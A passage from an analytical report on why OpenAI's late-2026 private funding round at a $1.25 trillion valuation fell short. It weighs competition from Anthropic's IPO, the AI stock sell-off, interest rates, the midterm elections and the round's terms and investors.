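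It also sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. Buyers paid $81 billion, while the original offering would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the proposed price range. The additional $20 billion was as much as OpenAI's reduced target.

Reports of the total disagree because they count different parts of the sale. Landymore gave $81 billion, Faisal gave more than $100 billion, and Pejic (2026) gave $107 billion in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. The company's own announcements resolve the disagreement. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) gave the number of shares in the main offering. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported the completed sale, including extra shares that the banks running the offering had an option to buy.

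| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in the main offering | 956 million | $79.4 billion |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Extra shares bought by the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The first two rows make up the $81 billion, and the private sale brings the total to $107 billion. Investors paid $119.5 billion in all, of which Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees.

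### Whether investors held cash back

In late October, large investors expected Anthropic to seek about $100 billion from the market within weeks. Many funds limit how much they put into one industry, and a manager who wanted a big allocation in Anthropic had a reason to keep cash ready. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* had already reported in June that analysts thought investors might not have the appetite for two large AI listings at once.

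Anthropic's shares were also easier to sell. *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) compares two buyers at the end of the second day of trading. One who had paid the IPO price was up 7% and one who had bought at the opening bell was down by a fifth, but either could sell that afternoon. An investor in OpenAI had to find a private buyer or wait for a listing that had no date.

There is little direct evidence that anyone held money back. The published accounts of the round quote no investor who did so. According to Kommersant's summary, The Wall Street Journal attributed the October 30 shortfall to cooling interest in AI and greater caution among investors. It mentioned Anthropic's strong results and coming IPO separately, as a contrast.

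OpenAI fell $19 billion short of its first target, about 16% of the $119.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its IPO, so a modest shift of money would have been enough to cause the shortfall. But much of the money Anthropic raised could never have gone to OpenAI, because most IPO buyers are not candidates for a private round. Funds that serve ordinary savers, for example, can often hold only small amounts of shares that they cannot readily sell.

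A more telling case is the seven technology companies in the private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia had promised OpenAI $30 billion in March. None of the seven is among the investors that the Financial Times expected to join OpenAI's autumn round. Faisal lists those investors as MGX of Abu Dhabi, Coatue, Founders Fund, SoftBank, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. So at least one of OpenAI's largest backers in the spring was buying Anthropic's shares in the autumn. But Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry and might have bought the shares regardless of how OpenAI's round was going.

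The weeks after Anthropic's IPO offer rough evidence against the explanation that investors were temporarily short of cash, at least for the big funds. Investors who had kept cash for Anthropic knew by November 20 how many shares they had received. They could have put what was left into OpenAI, which was still selling at the same price and had given them more time to commit, but the round was still unfilled on December 1. This doesn't apply to the wealthy individuals OpenAI had turned to for the rest of the money. They could buy Anthropic's shares in any amount through any broker from November 19, so Anthropic had only just begun competing for their money.

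### How the two prices compared

Investors were comparing the two companies well before Anthropic published its accounts, which is why OpenAI had produced its $70 billion revenue figure. After both companies filed in June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a quality score of 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8, and calculated that the market was paying $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI. It concluded that "one of these is mispriced." The scores are PitchBook's own judgment, but they show that the complaint about OpenAI's relative price predated the autumn round.

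The simplest comparison is between each company's price and its annualized revenue, taken as third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $67.8 billion, so its IPO price was 22 times revenue, against 31 times for OpenAI. On these figures, OpenAI was asking investors to pay about 40% more for each dollar of sales, even though its losses were much heavier.

The two revenue figures are not directly comparable, however, because Anthropic's is gross and OpenAI's is partly net. An exact conversion would require a breakdown of OpenAI's partner sales, but limits can be calculated without one.

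| Basis | Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports revenue | 22 | 31 |
| Both net of partners' share | 22 to 26 | 31 |
| Both gross, using OpenAI's $70 billion figure | 22 | 22 |

The second row uses Reuters' 16% estimate of the cloud partners' share. Even if every sale had gone through a partner, Anthropic's multiple would rise only to 26. The third row assumes that OpenAI's gross revenue was 40% higher than its net revenue throughout the quarter, the same ratio as $70 billion to $50 billion. On that assumption, OpenAI's multiple equals Anthropic's.

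Only an investor who accepted the $70 billion figure could regard the two companies as equally priced. If OpenAI's partners kept the same 16% as Anthropic's, OpenAI's gross multiple would be at least 26.

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money, whereas an IPO valuation normally counts the new shares. Subtracting the cash Anthropic raised would lower Anthropic's multiple to a little over 20, making the comparison less favorable to OpenAI.

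Accounting risk may also have affected the choice. In June, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that revenue in Anthropic's official accounts was likely to differ conspicuously from the annualized figure the company had been quoting. The difference turned out to be small. PitchBook had put annualized revenue at $47 billion, and the filing showed second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion a year. OpenAI's equivalent figure had just held up less well.

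*OpenAI罕见“落魄* (财联社, 2026) reports that one investor told the Financial Times the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI should differ by at least 20%. It put Anthropic's market value at $1.39 trillion at the time. On that basis, OpenAI was worth about $1.1 trillion, and its asking price was more than a tenth too high.

Pejic argues that OpenAI erred by putting consumers before businesses, and cites an estimate that Anthropic takes 55% of what companies spend on direct access to AI models. The estimate comes from an interested party, the venture capital firm Menlo, whose stake in Anthropic was worth about $25 billion after Anthropic's first week of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

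### What investors could have known by October 30

The order of events rules out some versions of the argument.

| Date | OpenAI's round | Anthropic's IPO |
|---|---|---|
| October 14–15 | | Press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion |
| October 22 | Price cut to $1.25 trillion reported | |
| October 26 | | Filing becomes public, with accounts to June 30 |
| October 30 | Deadline; $11 billion committed | |
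| November 2 | | Third-quarter results added |
| November 6 | First close | |
| November 18 | | Shares priced at $83 |
| December 1 | Remainder still unfilled | Shares trade above $110 |

OpenAI cut its price at least four days before Anthropic's filing became public, so the filing cannot have caused the cut. But investors already had unofficial figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first quarterly operating profit. By mid-October, Bloomberg and CNBC had reported Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

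Investors facing the October 30 deadline had four days to read the 421-page official document. The document made Anthropic look stronger than it was, because the accounts ended with the company's only profitable quarter of the past seven. News that Anthropic had returned to a loss came out the following Monday. Anyone who chose Anthropic over OpenAI that week was comparing OpenAI's current condition with Anthropic's best quarter.

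Investors also did not know Anthropic's share price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days after the deadline, still left the price and the number of shares blank. The $1.5 trillion price, the $119.5 billion raised and the first days of trading all came after OpenAI's first close, so only the expectation of a listing can explain why investors had committed just $11 billion by October 30.

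In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that Anthropic might go public as early as September. "That's OK, we are running our own race," she said, according to Tangermann. OpenAI still went to investors in September.

In October, investors also expected Anthropic to list at a higher price than it did, which made the comparison more favorable to OpenAI. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would have cost 29 times revenue, close to OpenAI's 31, and OpenAI's price would have looked high mainly because of its losses. At the actual IPO price, Anthropic cost 22 times revenue. The price comparison therefore explains the $9 billion still missing on December 1 better than it explains the shortfall at the deadline.

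### Whether the IPO could have helped OpenAI

A rival's successful listing can also attract buyers to OpenAI. It shows that the public will pay for shares in an AI model developer, which makes OpenAI's investors more likely to be able to sell theirs at a profit one day. It gives early backers, including Menlo, gains that they can eventually invest elsewhere. A high price for Anthropic also makes OpenAI look inexpensive if its price is lower.

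There was some basis for this hope. Dan Ives, an investment analyst quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, called the pricing "a big win for the tech sector". Pejic also accepts the general argument, writing that a wild and lasting rally would have suggested that the market could bear another, more speculative AI listing. But Anthropic's shares jumped on the first day and then slid, and a week before December 1 they were at about $82. In Pejic's view, this trapped OpenAI, because new investors would want a heavy discount to choose it over Anthropic, and a listing below $1.25 trillion would damage its reputation and bring in less cash.

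The Financial Times was less definite, commenting that it was too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface*, 2026).

On December 1, the day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's round was stuck, Anthropic's shares rose above $110, which brought the company's value back to about $2 trillion. OpenAI's asking price was then about 37% lower, which would satisfy even the investor who wanted a 20% gap. The newspaper's sources described talks held before the rise, so their accounts don't show how it affected demand. Pejic attributes the rise partly to Anthropic joining a major MSCI stock index, which obliges funds that copy the index to buy the shares, and partly to news about its models' ability to break encryption. Neither development gave investors much reason to pay more for OpenAI.

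## The view that the market turned

OpenAI began seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation at the end of September, when AI stocks were close to record prices. By October 30, when investors had to commit, chip stocks had lost more than 15% in a month. On this view, any AI company trying to raise $30 billion in those weeks would have struggled, whatever the state of its finances.

The most direct support is a Financial Times report that some investors reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell, summarized in Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. *OpenAI融資目標據報削100億美元*, a summary of the same report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, makes the stronger claim that the sell-off and Anthropic's coming IPO had made commitments harder to obtain, and that the reductions reflected growing unease about the sums going into AI. Dina's wording could describe a coincidence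 in time, but the report is still rare evidence of investors who had agreed to put in a certain sum and then changed their minds.

### The sell-off in AI stocks

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, closed at a record on October 6. The chipmaker Nvidia had risen for five trading days in a row and was worth almost $5.8 trillion at its peak that day, according to 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期*. Its competitor AMD reached a record value of $1.06 trillion.

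Two days later the Financial Times published OpenAI's lower revenue figure, and the Nasdaq fell 1.25%. The index fell more sharply on October 22, the day CNBC reported that OpenAI had cut its price. Stocks had been rising over the previous few sessions, according to dpa-AFX's *Nasdaq Pulls Back Sharply As AI Concerns Resurface* (2026). Mark (2026), in *AI spending doubts return as Nasdaq suffers its worst day since June*, on a small investment blog, calls October 22 the index's worst day in more than four months.

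The heaviest stock losses before the deadline followed company results. Shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell more than 12% on October 29, their worst day on record, after the company told investors it had used up more cash in the summer than in the spring. That evening Amazon reported it had used up $42.4 billion in cash over 12 months, and Intel gave a disappointing profit forecast (Associated Press' *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026)).

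On Friday, October 30, Intel lost 28.6%, AMD 10.9% and Nvidia 4.2%, according to Reuters figures in Times of Oman's *Wall Street tumbles as AI spending concerns trigger tech selloff* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 3.5% and finished its worst month since March 2025 (中财网's *美国股市：纳斯达克100指数重挫3.5%* (2026)). But Intel's fall is a poor measure of doubts about AI, because the company blamed weak demand for personal computers and had trouble supplying data-center parts.

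The table sets the Nasdaq Composite beside OpenAI's round. The figures for October 8 and 29 are calculated from closing levels and percentage changes.

| Date | Market news | Nasdaq Composite below its record | OpenAI's round |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Record close | 0% | OpenAI is asking for $1.4 trillion |
| October 8 | Oracle, Intel and CoreWeave fall more than 5% | 1.4% | Lower revenue figure published |
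| October 29 | Alphabet falls 12% | 5.1% | One day before the deadline |
| October 30 | Intel falls 28.6% | 7.8% | $11 billion committed |
| November 5 | Nasdaq falls 5.5% after the midterms | Nearly 12% | One day before the first close |

The day before the deadline, the Nasdaq was only about 5% below its record. Friday's drop came on the day of the deadline, so it can explain only late withdrawals or reductions. Investors who had decided on an amount earlier in the week were reacting to a smaller decline.

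The rest of the market was also doing well. All but two of the S&P 500's sectors rose in October, 中财网 reports, and 82% of the index's companies that had published third-quarter results had beaten analysts' forecasts. AI stocks had turned, but a fund with a broad mix of shares had not lost much.

### How falling share prices reach a private round

OpenAI's shares have no daily price, so investors judge them partly by the prices of similar listed companies. When those companies get cheaper, a fixed private price looks higher. OpenAI's September price would have dropped to about $1.33 trillion if it had fallen in line with the Nasdaq through October 29, and to $1.19 trillion or less if it had followed chip stocks through October 30. The actual price of $1.25 trillion is between the two, so the cut was reasonable for a fall of this size. But OpenAI had made the cut by October 22 and did not lower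 the price again when shares fell further.

Newspapers came closest to reporting this link. 金融界's *AI 热潮降温？* (2026), summarizing the Financial Times, describes investors as reassessing after technology stocks fell and worries about AI spending grew.

A falling market can also leave funds with less money to invest. Some hedge funds borrow against their shares and must repay part of the loan when the shares lose value, while others need cash for clients who want to withdraw. These are general effects, and the accounts of OpenAI's round do not describe them happening. They would affect some of the expected buyers much less than others. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia usually invest money that their clients have already promised by contract. Abu Dhabi's MGX is backed by a state whose income depends heavily on oil. The price of oil rose from about $104 a barrel on October 8 to $113.50 on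 October 30, although the war with Iran that kept prices high could also disrupt exports.

Many large pension funds and endowments are further limited by a cap on the share of their money that can go into unlisted companies. Suppose a fund has $100 billion, with $18 billion in unlisted companies and the rest in listed shares, and its cap is 20%. It can buy $2 billion more of unlisted companies. If its listed shares fall 7.8%, the whole fund shrinks to $93.6 billion and the cap to $18.7 billion. Its unlisted holdings are still valued at $18 billion because nobody has repriced them, so the fund can now buy only $0.7 billion more, just over a third of what it could buy before.

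That example assumes all the listed shares moved with the Nasdaq. The S&P 500 had fallen only about 3% from its high by October 30. For a fund whose shares followed that index, the room would have shrunk from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. The cap is a well-known problem in a general market crash, but in October it would have mattered mainly to funds that were already close to their limit or heavily invested in technology. This explanation, too, comes from general finance rather than the reporting on OpenAI.

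The expected IPO price probably mattered more. OpenAI presented the round as investors' "last chance" to buy before it listed in 2027, according to 金融界's summary. Buying early is attractive only if public investors will later pay more. An investor who buys at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expects a listing at $1.5 trillion a year later expects to gain 20%. If the October fall led that investor to lower the expected listing price by 7.8%, the expected gain would drop to 11%, a small return for holding hard-to-sell shares in a company with heavy losses. This calculation does not appear in the reports, but it follows from how OpenAI sold the round.

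OpenAI could have waited for prices to recover, since it still had most of the money promised in March. But Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish the round before Anthropic went public because the two companies drew on similar investors, as Dina notes. As a result, OpenAI was selling shares during the market's worst weeks of the autumn.

### Worries about spending, debt and regulation

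Investors' main worry in October was whether AI investment would ever earn an adequate return. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, told clients that AI stocks were entering a "show me" phase, the Associated Press reported. Alphabet and Amazon have large profitable businesses that help pay for their data centers. If investors sold even their shares because of how much cash the companies were using, they had more reason to be cautious about OpenAI, which had no comparable profits.

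Debt added to investors' worries. Tangermann connects OpenAI's shortfall to their questions about the industry's borrowing and lack of a clear path to profit. Dina's source for the shortfall is a Wall Street Journal article about a shortage of cheap money for building AI.

Interest rates had climbed late in the summer. In the week of October 8, the yields on 10-year and 30-year American government bonds reached their highest levels in 24 years, according to 凤凰网's *AI股集体下跌，纳指跌1.25%；油价和收益率施压* (2026). Higher rates raise the cost of borrowing for data centers and make profits far in the future worth less today. A dollar due in ten years is worth 66 cents now at a rate of 4.2% a year, but only 60 cents at 5.2%. Most of the profits that could justify OpenAI's price were years away.

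Rising interest rates cannot explain the late-October losses in AI stocks, though, because the 10-year yield fell from 5.227% on October 8 to 4.92% on October 30. Investors seem to have been moving money out of technology shares and into government bonds.

Borrowing costs still varied greatly between companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them, became a gauge of how nervous investors were. On November 5, insurance against its default cost a record 12.7% of the insured debt per year, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true probability may be lower, since sellers also charge for taking the risk.

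OpenAI also depended on this market. 郑 reports that OpenAI's chip partner Broadcom had held preliminary talks about $50 billion of debt to help OpenAI develop and buy custom chips, and that Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion of financing for OpenAI's data centers. If lenders demanded higher rates, OpenAI would have to pay them or sell more shares, and either would make its existing shares less valuable.

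Regulation became the main worry after the midterm elections of November 3, when Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships. Stocks rose on November 4 because investors were relieved that control of Congress was not in doubt (NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026)). *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) attributes the fall that followed to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data-center construction. Data-center stocks had already fallen during the rally.

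On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite had its largest one-day fall since April 2025. Nvidia lost 9% and AMD 17%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 together lost $2.5 trillion in market value. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the data-center capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to The Straits Times. Such delays would postpone some of OpenAI's bills, but also the computing power it needed for the growth that investors were paying for.

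The election came four days after the deadline, so its result cannot explain why OpenAI had only $11 billion in commitments on October 30. Some investors may have held back because they feared the result. The Associated Press described the market that day as increasingly shaky ahead of the vote, and AI as a concern for voters of both parties. But if most investors had expected a Democratic victory to stall data centers, stocks would have fallen mostly before November 3. The size of the later drop suggests the reaction took most of them by surprise.

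The election could have affected the search for the remaining $9 billion. Two French accounts of the November 6 payment, 24matins' *OpenAI : une nouvelle levée de fonds colossale* (2026) and Developpez's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars supplémentaires*, list the election result among the industry's uncertainties, but neither quotes an investor who stayed away because of it. The investors who had already committed paid OpenAI the day after the Nasdaq's worst fall in 19 months. Binding agreements may have required them to pay, so the payment is only modest evidence that they still liked the price.

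### OpenAI's part in the fall

OpenAI itself contributed to the first notable drop after the record. American indexes opened lower on October 8, and Wheatley reports that the losses accelerated after the Financial Times published the revenue figure. Doubts about OpenAI could therefore have led investors to mark down AI stocks, rather than falling stocks causing the doubts.

The day's market moves fit news about OpenAI better than news about oil or interest rates. The biggest losses were at companies that depended on AI spending. Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing power, fell 5.5%, and CoreWeave fell 8%. A 4% rise in oil was another possible cause, because it added to fears of inflation and higher interest rates, but bond yields fell in the afternoon and the Dow Jones index of large companies rose slightly.

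According to 鲍's summary in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, the Financial Times thought one private company's sales could move so many stocks because investors treated the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important measure of demand for AI. Chipmakers and cloud companies were building for customers whose needs investors could not observe directly. If OpenAI sold less than investors had thought, it might order fewer chips and rent fewer servers. The lower figure came from a different way of counting revenue, but investors who had relied on the higher one still had to lower their estimate.

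Doubts about OpenAI's revenue lowered its suppliers' share prices, and those lower prices could in turn have made OpenAI look expensive at $1.4 trillion. An investor who cut a commitment "because AI stocks fell" might have been reacting indirectly to OpenAI's own figures, so it is hard to treat the market and the company's finances as separate explanations for what happened in the first half of October.

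The overlap was smaller by the end of the month. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 340 points on October 8, roughly a sixth of the 2,150 points it lost between its record and October 30. The later falls had separate causes in the results of Alphabet, Amazon and Intel. Doubts about OpenAI may have made investors quicker to sell on that news, but nothing OpenAI told its investors caused Alphabet to use up more cash in the summer. A good part of the market's weakness on deadline day was therefore outside OpenAI's control.

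### How Anthropic fared in the same market

If the market had closed to every AI company, Anthropic should have struggled too, and for a time it seemed to. According to 24matins, Bloomberg reported around November 6 that some potential buyers of Anthropic's IPO shares were considering a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, compared with the $2 trillion investors had expected a month earlier. After the November 5 crash, some analysts wondered whether the company would have to delay its listing.

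Anthropic listed two weeks later at $1.5 trillion and sold far more stock than OpenAI had offered. Its price was 25% below the $2 trillion investors had early on expected, while OpenAI's was 11% below its first request. A 25% reduction would have brought OpenAI's price to $1.05 trillion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had never formally asked for $2 trillion. Still, it suggests that an AI company could raise money in November if its price came down far enough.

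But Anthropic had smaller losses and shares that buyers could quickly resell, and its sale came after prices had begun to recover. So its success does not prove that OpenAI could have raised $30 billion in October, even at a lower price. A private round of similar size in the same weeks would be a better test, but very few private companies have tried to raise that much at once.

Events after the crash are harder to explain on this view. A market ticker on 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI raises $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion private valuation* (2026), a page from November 12, put the Nasdaq 100 at 28,469, slightly above its October 30 close. The page also repeats a claim by the prediction market Kalshi that OpenAI had now raised $15 billion. Its only source is Kalshi's post on X, so the figure is much less reliable than the $11 billion. If it was correct, another $4 billion had arrived within a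 week as share prices recovered, as the market explanation would predict. But OpenAI still needed $5 billion, and on December 1, nearly three weeks later, it had not filled the round.

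## How OpenAI changed the deal, and the case that this was ordinary bargaining

Between late September and November 6, OpenAI lowered its price, set investors a deadline, cut its fundraising target, took the money in stages and began looking for individual buyers. Sellers often make such changes, though each could also be a sign of weak demand. On the most favorable account, OpenAI asked for too much, listened to its buyers and settled at a price still far above that of its previous round.

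### From $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion

Investors opened in mid-September by offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI believed it should get at least $1.5 trillion, according to a New York Times report summarized in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI based its figure on its latest models and growing demand for its coding tool, Codex. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* also put the early talks at $1.2 trillion or more.

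Two weeks later OpenAI was asking for a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's original story, which The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). The later $1.25 trillion was also pre-money by most accounts, so the cut was 11%, not 9%. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) instead attributes a post-money figure to the Financial Times. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the pre-money figure in a television interview on November 6, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The price is therefore one of the few facts about the round that do not rest on unnamed sources.

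OpenAI lowered its valuation because some investors had objected to $1.4 trillion. The cut means it must sell only slightly more of the company to raise $20 billion, 1.57% instead of 1.41%. The difference is worth about $2 billion.

The cost to OpenAI's existing shareholders was larger, though only on paper. Their shares, including employees' shares, were worth 11% less than OpenAI had hoped, and buyers in an IPO would start from a lower reference price. Some shareholders also record changes in the value of their stakes in their own accounts. Ehsan cites Microsoft, whose OpenAI stake added $207 million to its net income in the September quarter. A smaller rise in OpenAI's valuation means smaller gains later, though Ehsan considers this minor compared with the growth of Microsoft's cloud business.

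### The deadline and the smaller target

On October 22 OpenAI gave investors until the end of the following week to sign. A deadline discourages investors from waiting to see what others do, and this one was also supposed to bring the money in before Anthropic's listing. But a fund that has to decide quickly may commit less. Some investors reduced their allocations at the deadline, according to HedgeCo.Net's summary of a Financial Times report. Press accounts do not name these investors or report how much they cut or how many already owned OpenAI shares.

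The deadline also produced a definite total on a known date, and newspapers reported the figure within hours. Without a deadline, OpenAI could have kept describing the talks as unfinished.

OpenAI responded by lowering its target to $20 billion. In September, Bloomberg's sources had said that OpenAI wanted "at least" $30 billion. By October 22, CNBC was reporting "up to" $30 billion, so the minimum had become a maximum, and by the end of the month the maximum was $20 billion. With the lower target, the $11 billion filled more than half the round, which might reassure anyone still deciding.

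In exchange, OpenAI raised less money to finance a delay in its listing, which was one purpose of the round. In September one person told Bloomberg that the new money could let the company delay the listing by one or two quarters, Dina reports. The original $30 billion would have covered a little over two quarters of operating losses, but the $11 billion that arrived would not cover one. OpenAI had other cash, so it did not have to list sooner.

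### Taking the money in stages

By October 31, the first close was expected to fall short of the new target, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured as First Close Is Expected to Miss* (2026). OpenAI still went ahead, and collecting from the investors who were ready kept them from backing out while it looked for others. That was a real risk in a week when the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in one day.

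The drawback of keeping the round open was that it rewarded investors for waiting, which the deadline was meant to prevent. Investors who paid on November 6 took the risk of whatever happened next. Those who held off could watch Anthropic's IPO, then buy OpenAI at the same price if AI stocks had soared or stay out if they had crashed. A company can offset this advantage by giving early investors better terms or a larger allocation, but the published accounts don't mention OpenAI doing either.

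OpenAI had used staged payments before. Its $40 billion round in 2025 began with $10 billion, three-quarters of it from SoftBank, and the rest was due by the end of that year. In August 2025 the company raised another $8.3 billion at the same valuation, according to Fortune (2025), which cites a New York Times report that investors had asked for five times the amount on offer. Some early backers were reportedly frustrated because OpenAI gave them smaller allocations to make room for new investors.

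OpenAI cut investors' allocations in 2025 because it had too many buyers, but in 2026 investors cut their own. The staging alone is therefore weak evidence about demand.

### The turn to individual investors

At the end of October, OpenAI planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals. A week later, Bloomberg reported that the company was also working with investment banks to reach retail investors, ordinary people who invest their own savings (杨, 2026, *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*). These buyers were still a possible source of money despite the big funds' doubts. HedgeCo.Net describes the move as part of a pattern in which the largest private technology companies look to private wealth as institutions become more selective.

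Raising billions this way is slow. To raise $9 billion, OpenAI would need 1,800 family offices investing $5 million each, or 90,000 people investing $100,000 each. Banks usually pool their clients' money in a fund that buys the shares, and they charge a fee. American law restricts most private share sales to people above certain levels of income or wealth, so "retail" probably meant well-off bank customers rather than the general public.

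Turning to individual investors also made the round look weaker. If OpenAI offers shares to an adviser's clients after large funds bought less than it wanted, the adviser will naturally ask why the funds didn't buy more. Individuals also have less opportunity than a large fund to question the company about its accounts, so they have more reason to rely on the funds' decisions.

### Who invested

Together, the newsrooms name seven investors, but they disagree about when each took part. The table's March column combines Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026), published a week before that round closed, with later reports of SoftBank's $30 billion.

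| Investor | Named in the first close by | Named in the wider round by | Named in the March round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coatue | Bloomberg | Financial Times | Yes |
| T. Rowe Price | Bloomberg | – | Yes |
| SoftBank | Reuters | Bloomberg, Financial Times | Yes |
| MGX | Reuters | Financial Times | Yes |
| Sequoia Capital | – | Bloomberg, Financial Times | No |
| Founders Fund | – | Bloomberg, Financial Times | No |
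| Andreessen Horowitz | – | Bloomberg, Financial Times | Yes |

Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX had taken part in the $11 billion. Bloomberg's sources named the American investment firm Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price in the first close. They listed SoftBank among the other investors in the round and said a group from the United Arab Emirates was taking part, without placing it in the first close. Both accounts can be true if Bloomberg's sources named only some of the investors in the first close. Otherwise, one newsroom's sources were wrong about SoftBank, which matters because SoftBank is large enough to have supplied much of the money alone.

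CNBC reported that investors from the UAE were leading the round with Coatue, while Bloomberg said only that Coatue was in talks to co-lead it. Neither said how much any investor put in. Deutscher suggested that Microsoft might participate because it had joined at least four earlier rounds, but none of the lists of investors includes it. Dina reports that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, held talks with OpenAI, but it is not on the lists either. The lists also omit several firms that Bloomberg had linked to the March round, including Thrive Capital, TPG and Altimeter. Such lists are rarely complete, so a missing name does not prove that a firm declined.

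Five of the seven had also been reported as investors in the March round, so OpenAI relied heavily on existing shareholders. In December, an adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, Faisal reports. The adviser worked with wealthy clients who had stayed out, and may have been repeating what others in the business were saying. The newspaper did not report which investors were pressured or how.

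Existing shareholders had reasons to help even without pressure. At the November price, shares that SoftBank had agreed in March to buy for $30 billion were worth about $44 billion, a paper gain of $14 billion, which was more than the entire first close. A failed round, or one at a much lower price, would have put that gain in doubt, so SoftBank could sensibly invest more to support the price even if it thought the new shares a little expensive. The $11 billion is therefore weaker evidence that $1.25 trillion was a fair price than the same sum from new investors would have been.

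The UAE investors may have had another motive. One person told CNBC that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the country at the same time. No reporter has said that either deal depended on the other. If they were connected, the investors could have accepted a higher share price in return for other business from OpenAI, as its chip and cloud suppliers could in March.

### Terms that remain unknown

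Ehsan writes that OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the round or how it would use the money. Press accounts give the valuation and the total, but not:

- the class of shares sold
- any protection for investors if the IPO price is lower
- limits on reselling the shares
- the fees that individual investors would pay

The most important of these is probably protection against a low IPO price. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless feeling towards AI improved, Faisal reports. Investors who buy shortly before a listing sometimes negotiate a ratchet, a promise of extra shares if the IPO price is below what they paid. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, the shares bought for $11 billion would be worth $8.8 billion, and a full ratchet would require OpenAI to give the investors another $2.2 billion of stock, about 0.2% of the company.

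A ratchet would thus have been a cheap way for OpenAI to keep its headline price while reducing investors' risk. If OpenAI granted one, the shares sold in the $11 billion round were worth more to investors than the $1.25 trillion valuation implies, and the effective price cut was larger than 11%. If it refused, some of the investors' reluctance may have been about this risk rather than the price. Either is possible on the published evidence.

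The class of shares probably mattered less. Private investors usually receive preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. That helps in a collapse, but it would not help an investor who feared a listing at $1 trillion, because preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones at an IPO.

Early shareholders often have to wait about six months after an IPO before they can sell. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to the Financial Times, so a similar limit would tie up investors' money until the second half of that year.

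Fees would matter most to the individuals OpenAI was now courting. If a bank charged 3% at the start and took 20% of any profit, a client who put in $100,000 would have about $113,000 after a 20% rise in OpenAI's share price. If the price did not move, the client would lose 3%. An offer that was only moderately attractive to a fund buying directly could look poor to a client paying these fees.

No press account attributes the shortfall to these terms. Investors and advisers complained to reporters about the price, OpenAI's use of cash and how little they could see of its finances. That is some evidence that the other terms were unremarkable, although investors bound by confidentiality could more easily complain about a publicly known price than about an unpublished clause.

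### The case that this was ordinary bargaining

OpenAI has argued for the benign view through Friar. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg on the first close, but in interviews that Friday Friar said the price was almost 50% above March's and the round remained open (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026)). Asked about the election, Friar said, "The demand for AI is real." HedgeCo.Net similarly describes a sought-after company negotiating the size of its round in a weak market.

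The price history supports the view that this was ordinary bargaining. Investors offered $1.2 trillion, OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion, and they settled on $1.25 trillion, much closer to the investors' offer. Most sellers would still accept that result, since OpenAI's share price had risen by nearly half in eight months, during a fall in AI stocks.

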